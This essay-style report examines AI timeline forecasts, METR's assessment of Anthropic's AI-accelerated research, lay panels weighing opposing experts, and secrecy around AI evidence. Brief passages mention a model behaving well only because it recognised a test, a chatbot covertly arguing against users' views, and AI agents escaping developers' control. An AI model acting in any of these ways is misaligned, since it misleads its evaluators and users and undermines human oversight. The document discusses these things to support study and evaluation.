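Many of LEAP's forecasts about AI's abilities were out of date almost as soon as the panellists made them. When the survey on timelines opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took people an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the median forecasts of the other two groups.

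The same answers show that all three groups expected progress to slow sharply. They forecast roughly one doubling between April and the end of 2026. After that, the dates in the table for reaching eight hours imply a doubling only about every 15 months for the superforecasters, nearly three years for the experts and more than seven years for the public. Nothing in the record of the previous few years suggested a slowdown as large as the public's.

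A coding test produced a bigger surprise. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15, but it still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

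AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert among 277 gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences had given a median date of about 2054 for a similar achievement, almost three decades too late despite their deep knowledge of machine learning.

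Some panellists were much closer to the truth than the panel's medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of 60 per cent or more on the coding test by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panellists as more questions resolve and to see what else they believe.

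Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Someone who assumed that AI would change everything faster than the experts expected would have been right about test scores but wrong about the economy.

People who judge badly at first can still do well if they learn quickly. The institute asked the same panellists in 2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. On this question at least, the superforecasters halved their distance from the experts over the nine months, while the public's distance grew.

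### The revisions of November 2026

Specialists who work full-time on AI timelines have also had to revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote the scenario "AI 2027", which many readers considered alarmist when it appeared in 2025. Its members later moved their expected dates further away, then closer again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

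Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. From these figures, they calculated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure that high by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The LEAP experts' figures from the spring imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is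 less demanding.

Others moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. But these revisions are not independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on theirs, Patel also cites it, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the wave of revisions as a response to it. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the best-known forecasters are wrong for the same reason.

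Forecasters should also revise less in response to a surprising measurement if it is noisy. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large, and an evaluator would report one 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent if it were not. After such a report, the forecaster should raise the chance to about 14 per cent. If the evaluator would report a false speed-up only 5 per cent of the time, the forecaster should raise it to 40 per cent. How far to revise depends on how reliable METR's methods are. Judging that takes specialist knowledge, and is harder still for anyone who cannot see the redacted evidence.

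Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were revising their views too quickly. One reason is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would account for part of the speed-up. Another is that the gains reported in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, which reached a factor of 12, seem implausibly high. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up about 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep using the best models instead of an older one, which Tadepalli calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but insiders' answers,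 like the public's, may also depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Tadepalli's other objection is that evidence of AI speeding up AI research, such as METR's, does not show that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in medicine, law or management, where useful data may be slow to collect. METR's report therefore gives people who already doubted this no reason to change their minds.

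The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of AI surpassing human experts in everything before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both nevertheless agreed that the danger was serious enough to need a plan now, so their disagreement over dates may matter less to some decisions than it first appears.

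### Who came closest

People closer to the technology have mostly made better forecasts of the pace of AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public and the superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The superforecasters' poor result may not last, since by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

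The leaders' record is more mixed than this summary suggests. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Leaders also raise money by promising rapid progress, so their forecasts would probably be just as optimistic if AI were advancing slowly. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly the equal of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely and credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to define the terms more clearly and name earlier milestones to check. Outsiders can't make much use of an insider's forecast if they can't tell when it has failed.

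Widening a group improves its average when the newcomers' errors offset the experts'. In these results, the public erred in the same direction as the experts on most questions about AI's abilities, and by more, so adding the public's estimates would have made the panel's average worse. Adding company leaders' estimates would have improved it, despite their obvious conflicts of interest. The best way to get accurate capability forecasts would have been to combine experts and insiders, and to check the result against a simple extension of the trend.

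The record supports part of the expertise objection. Laypeople have made systematic errors about AI's abilities, as Caplan and Brennan would predict. But experts made the same kind of systematic errors, so agreement among them did not guarantee accuracy. The superforecasters, who mostly lack specialist training, did about as well as the experts on the tournament's questions as a whole. This suggests that selecting people for their forecasting record can replace some specialist knowledge, at least where such a record exists.

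### Questions that nobody can score yet

None of this shows whose estimate of catastrophic risk is best. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give high or low estimates of the danger. Someone who trusts superforecasters on extinction because they forecast elections well, or AI experts because they forecast test scores better, is assuming a connection that researchers looked for but did not find, although 38 questions may be too few to reveal it.

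Some forecasts can soon be checked against the FBI's cybercrime figures for 2026. LEAP's median expert expected losses that year of $25 billion under slow AI progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

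Even a clear event may not settle a forecast. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

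A single outcome is also weak evidence of who judges well. If a major harm event happens by 2050, the experts' forecast of 62 per cent will look better than the public's 35 per cent by a factor of only about 1.8, and if none happens, the public's will look better by about 1.7. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 0.08 per cent chance will look better than one who gave it 1 per cent by a factor of only about 1.01.

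## Lay panels that hear opposing experts

Juries often have to choose between two expert witnesses whose science they could not do themselves. Some defenders of wider participation think citizens could judge AI risk in the same way. A panel member would only need to judge which of two specialists is more likely to be right, even without knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The public's poor record at forecasting AI in surveys does not refute this, because the respondents answered without hearing specialists argue.

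The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople who rely on an expert do so blindly, since they lack the expert's reasons. Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five things a novice could use to compare experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

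### Judging the experts instead of the science

Novices cannot check most of what an expert says, but they can see whether the expert answers objections. Suppose an evaluator says that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and the developer's scientist never replies. A panel can notice the silence without knowing how to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Goldman counts such a failure to reply as some evidence of who knows more, but warns that quick and smooth replies may only reflect coaching. Witnesses can now get such coaching easily by asking a language model for a fluent answer to every likely objection.

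Agreement among experts, like agreement among voters, is weaker evidence if their opinions have a common source. How much weaker depends on how critically they follow one another. Suppose an expert warns that a model is dangerous, and that she gives such warnings about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. A panel that began with even odds should now put the probability of danger at 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the panel should raise its estimate to 94 per cent. If the second expert endorses whatever the first one says, the estimate should stay at 80 per cent. If he endorses 90 per cent of her correct warnings and 60 per cent of her false ones, his endorsement of this warning should raise the estimate to about 86 per cent.

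A panel rarely knows which of these cases it is in. In November 2026, when forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI, many experts seemed to agree, but several of them were relying on the same METR report. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts does not hold in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow, because that choice is some evidence about the leader.

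Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the facts and methods that the examiners accept. In AI, a credential may also be in the wrong subject. In Field's survey, 58 per cent of AI experts were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead required its experts to have two years of work on AI risk or three substantial pieces of writing. People who meet that standard know the subject, but most of them probably chose it because they already thought the risks were serious.

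A novice can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. But a panel that knew these figures would be sensible to give more weight to a company's bad news about its own product than to its good news.

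This is harder to apply to AI because a developer benefits if people think its model is safe enough to use, but also if they think it is powerful, and a warning about danger suggests power. Critics may depend on donors who worry about AI. Only 4 per cent of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worked at frontier AI companies and 45 per cent at universities, so an organiser can find witnesses whom no developer employs. However, few university researchers have tested a model before its release. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is a bigger problem than one person's salary, because any other expert the novice consults will probably have it too.

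Goldman suggests that track records may be the best cue to which expert to trust. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not. A panel could ask every witness for dated predictions about AI and check them against public test results. It would need to see all the predictions, including the wrong ones, because if 64 people guess the answers to six yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all six right by luck.

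However, the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggested that a track record in forecasting AI's abilities is not necessarily a guide to catastrophic risk. A panel could therefore use track records to decide whom to believe about next year's models, but would have little to go on when one witness put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, casting doubt on whether novices who weigh up conflicting experts will reliably reach a better justified judgment.

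### Experiments with opposed advocates

Researchers can test whether laypeople choose well between opposing advocates, provided the researchers know the right answer. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 with ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and the 3D printing of human organs. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, and said how confident they were. They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, argued for opposite statements. After reading it, they chose again.

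Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 answered correctly beforehand and 53 did afterwards, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within what chance could produce. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than among those who read a debate.

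The samples are small. With 92 people, the range of uncertainty around the final figure is about 47 to 68 per cent, so the debates improved people's answers but did not clearly make them better than a coin toss. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups, 57.6 against 48.8 per cent, could also be due to chance. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants held a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist in the subjects checked them.

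The comparison was also unfair to single experts, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design and gives enough detail to show how much this matters. In that study, 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates between two AI advocates. With one adviser, who was wrong about half the time, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

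However, people ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the single adviser was right, and in about 37 per cent when it was wrong. On these figures, a single adviser would have had to be right more than about 70 per cent of the time to leave people more accurate than a debate did. Hearing both sides is therefore a good precaution when nobody knows which expert to trust, but it also gives a hearing to whoever is wrong. If an organiser can identify an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, the panel would do better to hear only that expert, and better still to adopt the expert's answer without voting.

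### Voting and talking after the debate

Carro and colleagues obtained their highest figure, 65.3 per cent, by combining people's answers. They took people from three of their experiments who had read the same debate and sorted them into 72 groups of three after the fact, rather than assembling panels. When they weighted each answer by the person's confidence, 47 of the 72 groups were right, compared with 33 before the debates. A simple majority vote got 45 right, only two fewer.

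Condorcet's theorem predicts a gain of about this size. Across the three experiments, about 59 per cent of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three such people voted independently, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the simple majorities were right in 62.5 per cent of groups.

The make-up of a group mattered far more than how its votes were counted. The confidence-weighted vote was right 86 per cent of the time when at least two of the three members had begun with a true general belief about the subject, but only 44 per cent of the time when at least two had begun with a false one. Even so, the groups that began with a false belief had improved by 25 percentage points. If most of the public starts with the same misconception about AI, a panel drawn at random will usually share it, and these results suggest that a short debate would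 often fail to remove it.

Weighting votes by confidence relies on confident people being right more often, and after the debates they were. About 61 per cent of all answers were correct, compared with three quarters of those given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 28 per cent of the total. People who questioned a single adviser became much more confident but no more accurate, so weighting votes by confidence after a one-sided briefing could give extra influence to the people the briefing had misled.

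After reading the debate, some participants also discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose again. Discussion helps more when members know different things, but everyone in a group had read the same text.

Judging AI risk would be harder than these tasks in some ways. In every debate one statement was true, whereas two witnesses who disagree about an AI system can both be wrong. The advocates were copies of one model and so equally skilled, but a real witness who is wrong may speak better than one who is right. Panel members would also all hear the same witnesses, so one misleading argument could persuade most of them at once, and a larger panel would not correct the mistake. A citizens' assembly, however, can spend weeks rather than minutes on a question and can call witnesses back,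 which might help its members a good deal. No experiment has yet tested that on questions about AI with known answers.

### What public deliberations on AI have measured

Several organisations have brought members of the public together to consider AI. The largest series is Meta's Community Forums, which Meta runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab using James Fishkin's method of deliberative polling. A representative sample answers the same survey before and after reading briefing materials, talking in small groups and questioning a panel of experts.

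The 2023 forum, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A 2024 forum on AI agents had participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees, while a control group only took the surveys. The table shows some of the changes that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported, as percentages of participants.

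| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No answer before | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide for themselves what to record | 18.2 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and record | 72.5 | 85.5 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Workplaces and schools set rules for their own premises | 62.7 | 80.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| There are no rules for using the glasses in public | 35.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

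Participants formed opinions, and many changed the ones they had. The share with no answer fell on every proposal. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose what to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent, mostly because people who were undecided or in the middle came to oppose them. But none of these proposals has a correct answer that the organisers could have checked opinions against, so the results don't establish whether participants' judgment improved.

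The forums also asked whether AI has a positive effect on people's lives. The share who said yes rose during the event in all ten national samples, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Among Americans it rose from 50 to 54 per cent in 2023 and from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025. The American share before deliberation was therefore 12 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a larger change than the rise during either forum. Participants may have learned about benefits they had overlooked, or materials prepared for an AI company's event may have made AI look better than it is. A control group can show that the event caused a change, but not which explanation is right.

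The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that the views of people who used AI and people who did not had generally moved closer together after the 2023 forum. This is evidence about polarisation and doesn't show whether their judgments became more accurate.

Knowledge gain is closer to a measure of accuracy. Deliberative polls usually include factual questions, and participants usually answer more of them correctly afterwards. This shows that people learned from the materials, but not that they can use what they learned to judge questions the materials don't settle. Someone may learn what an AI agent is, and what its makers say it can do, without getting any better at estimating how often it will leak a user's bank details.

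Other exercises have measured preferences too. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which companies including Microsoft and PayPal joined, had 503 participants in India and the United States. Participants supported using agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks, were cautious about complex medical and financial ones, and accepted more autonomy if users had to give final approval. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's law on AI in consumer decisions. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, that law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not the generative systems behind most worries about catastrophe.

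In two well-known exercises from 2023, participants did not hear from experts. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's experiment with about 1,000 Americans, participants voted online on statements that other participants had written. The resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one and about as good at mathematics and general knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked another 1,000 or so Americans to rank what mattered most for making AI safe. A developer can learn from such a ranking what people want it to work on, but people can rank a danger high even though it is very unlikely, or low because few of them have heard of it.

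Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe a deliberative poll as a picture of what the public would think, within a fixed set of options, if it had a better chance to consider an issue. A larger or more representative sample makes that picture more accurate. But whether an informed public would consider a model safe is a separate question from whether it is safe.

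Organisers could test participants' accuracy at little extra cost by asking them to forecast things that will be known within a year, such as how AI will score on a certain test or how many serious incidents developers will report. If organisers randomly assigned participants to hear the witnesses, read a written summary or do neither before forecasting, they could later see whether hearing the witnesses had helped, and whether it had helped more than the summary.

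### Who chooses the witnesses

A panel can judge only between the experts it hears. At the 2025 forum on AI glasses, an advisory committee approved the briefing materials and also supplied many of the experts who answered questions. The small groups wrote their own questions, but if the materials left out a danger, participants had little chance of hearing about it from experts on the committee that had approved those materials. Over half of the participants also consulted a chatbot that could answer only from the same materials. This kept the chatbot from introducing its own errors, but it also meant that the briefing, the experts and the chatbot could all leave out the same danger.

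Each reasonable way to choose witnesses has a drawback. If a fifth of specialists think a system is dangerous and an organiser invites one witness from each side, the panel may conclude that the field is evenly split. If the organiser instead picks five specialists at random, there is about a one in three chance that none of them thinks the system is dangerous. Telling the panel how opinion divides in the field would correct the false impression of balance, but the organiser would first have to decide who counts as a specialist. The earlier forecasts showed that opinion would divide quite differently among AI researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters.

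Courts handle this partly by letting each side choose its witnesses and having a judge screen them. Goldman notes that from 1923 until 1993, the governing test in American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in the relevant field. The Supreme Court then made acceptance one factor among several. A strict general-acceptance test would be risky for panels on AI because in 2021 it might have excluded warnings about AI agents escaping their developers' control, which few machine learning researchers then took seriously.

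Letting opposing parties choose witnesses would at least keep one organiser's oversights from limiting what a panel hears. A developer could nominate some witnesses and its strongest critics could nominate others, and the panel could call more people after hearing them. But critics may not be able to spend as much as a developer on preparation, and some dangers have no organised critics to nominate anyone. Asking each witness to name the best argument against their own view, and the person who makes it best, would be an easy way to find some of the people an organiser had missed.

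### Persuasive AI advisers

AI systems increasingly run deliberations as well as being their subject. At Meta's 2025 forum, software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and helped groups write their questions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that a few private firms control such tools and that there is no established international standard for them. Weinberg also warns that software which summarises thousands of comments tends to lose uncommon views. This is a serious fault when people are searching for flaws, because only a few of them may notice a particular flaw.

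Weinberg also worries that AI tools could give each participant different background information, so that people in the same discussion start from different facts. This might even improve accuracy by making their errors more independent, unless one model wrote everyone's material.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. A witness who is wrong but prepares with AI could therefore be more convincing than one who is right and prepares without it.

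Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot quietly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A slight slant in the assistants panel members use at home may therefore matter less than many people fear. An AI adviser that argues directly about the panel's question is more dangerous. Neither study shows that AI moves people towards falsehood, since a persuasive system can also argue for the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the wrong answer changed it in three quarters of the sessions where a single adviser correctly contradicted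 them, and people who started with the right answer gave it up in half of the sessions where the adviser was wrong.

Two opposed AI advocates would give a panel some protection, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But two copies of one model draw on the same knowledge, so neither can raise a fact that the model lacks. If the panel is judging that model's safety, the model's developer also has an interest in how well each copy argues. Using models from different companies would reduce both problems, and a human witness added to each side might know about a failure that the models have no information about.

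## Secret evidence

According to the secrecy objection, adding people to a judgment about AI risk cannot improve it much, because the newcomers will never see the evidence that matters most. An organiser could show them this evidence, but each extra person who sees it makes a leak more likely, and some of it could help people build weapons. The obstacle applies to outside specialists as well as to the public. A university virologist may know more about a pathogen than anyone at an AI company and still be unable to say how much an unreleased model would help an attacker.

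Neither voting nor discussion solves the problem of secret evidence, because people outside a company mostly rely on the same published material and can't pool facts that nobody present is free to disclose.

### What companies and governments keep back

Developers use their newest models internally before the public hears of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, highlights the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees, a simple but useful fact from METR's work at the company. Anyone who follows only public launches will not know that such a model exists, or that it may already be helping to build the next one.

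Developers also withhold most of what would show how fast their research is going, such as the progress of training runs, their use of computing power and their forecasts for future models. Rivals could use all of this. Developers give few details of their security because a full account would help thieves, but the risk of theft depends on those details. The same conflict arises with biological and cyber tests. If a model correctly explains a hard step in making a pathogen, that is strong evidence of danger, but publishing the explanation could help someone make the pathogen.

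Governments withhold the results of their own tests, and sometimes the rules as well. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A detailed test result might show an attacker which model to use, but it is much harder to see how knowing who runs the tests or what counts as failing one would help. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how reassured to be when the government lets a model through.

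Some evidence is missing because nobody collected it, so better access to files would not provide it. For example, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts the dangers of spreading true information into types. Data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. So can an idea, since learning that a method works can be enough to make a capable person look for it. Drawing attention to public facts can also help an attacker who had not realised which of them mattered. This makes redaction difficult, because a list of the cuts may show readers where to look. METR wrote that some of the cuts in its November assessment of Anthropic were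 hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove.

Bostrom's typology also includes the loss a firm suffers when a competitor learns its methods. Anthropic's stated reason for those cuts is that the material could speed up other AI developers. Such a speedup would cost Anthropic money if a rival caught up, and it would endanger the public by leaving less time to make AI safe. Someone who can't see the material can't tell which concern mattered more in the decision.

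Experts can also disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board recommended that two journals leave key details out of papers on how H5N1 bird flu could start spreading between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Other scientists wanted to know the mutations so they could watch for them in the wild. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in full that year.

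Outsiders can learn something from a missing result if they know why the developer withholds results. Suppose a safety test is as likely to give a worrying result as a reassuring one, and 30 per cent of results of either kind contain details too dangerous to publish. If the developer withholds only those, a missing result is still equally likely to be worrying or reassuring. If it also withholds half of the other worrying results, a missing result is worrying about 68 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need to know the developer's rule for withholding, which is one reason METR insists on the right to disclose that a company has made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the material removed.

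### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, a claim repeated in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor of just under two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

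METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

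The evidence METR could publish rests on a score that combines the results of many tests. Anthropic's models had improved on this score about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR's final estimate of about two also drew on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that estimate.

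METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version had not learned that Anthropic itself thought the true figure might be above two, which matters more than the small difference between 1.97 and 2. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that it had been wrong in August.

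METR had corrected Anthropic before. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Six months later METR found evidence of such a speed-up. In both cases METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its existing models was low.

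These corrections support the case for outside review, since a company's staff share an interest in a reassuring answer, and people without that interest found mistakes in the company's account. They also support the secrecy objection, because the people who found the mistakes were specialists the company had let in. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the evidence. Mowshowitz also explains that someone who saw only public models could have believed that the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's model Mythos was a single step, and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Data on the company's internal models made that belief hard to maintain.

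Earlier work with public data had also been inconclusive. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best-fitting trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But several other curves fit almost as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

Still, a researcher using only public figures had come close to METR's answer months earlier. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. But if the code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.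 Output per researcher also differs from the pace at which models improve, because researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for the computing power to run them.

Access changed the estimate surprisingly little. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9. Access mattered more for judging how reliable the estimate was, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence on that point, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

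A committee of the British House of Commons has since tried to see the redacted parts. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted text. White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week. He argued that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

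### Does secret information improve judgment?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a perfectly rational person can never expect free extra evidence to make their decisions worse. Real people may overestimate how much extra evidence helps them. In an experiment in the early 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight experienced horse-racing handicappers 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts about the horses in past races. As they saw more facts, the handicappers became much more confident but no more accurate. However, they had chosen which facts to see first, so the later ones were probably the least useful, whereas secret evidence about AI could include some of the most useful facts.

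People also seem to value information more because it is secret. In 2014, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd showed people the same foreign policy documents, telling some that the documents had been secret and others that they had been public. People thought the information was better when they believed it had been secret. A panel that hears "we have seen data we can't show you" may therefore give the speaker more credit than the data would justify.

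Defenders of outside judgment often cite a result from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm began funding in 2011. The newspaper columnist David Ignatius reported in 2013 that its best forecasters, without access to secrets, did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Tetlock, who helped lead the winning team, repeated the claim in a popular book on superforecasters.

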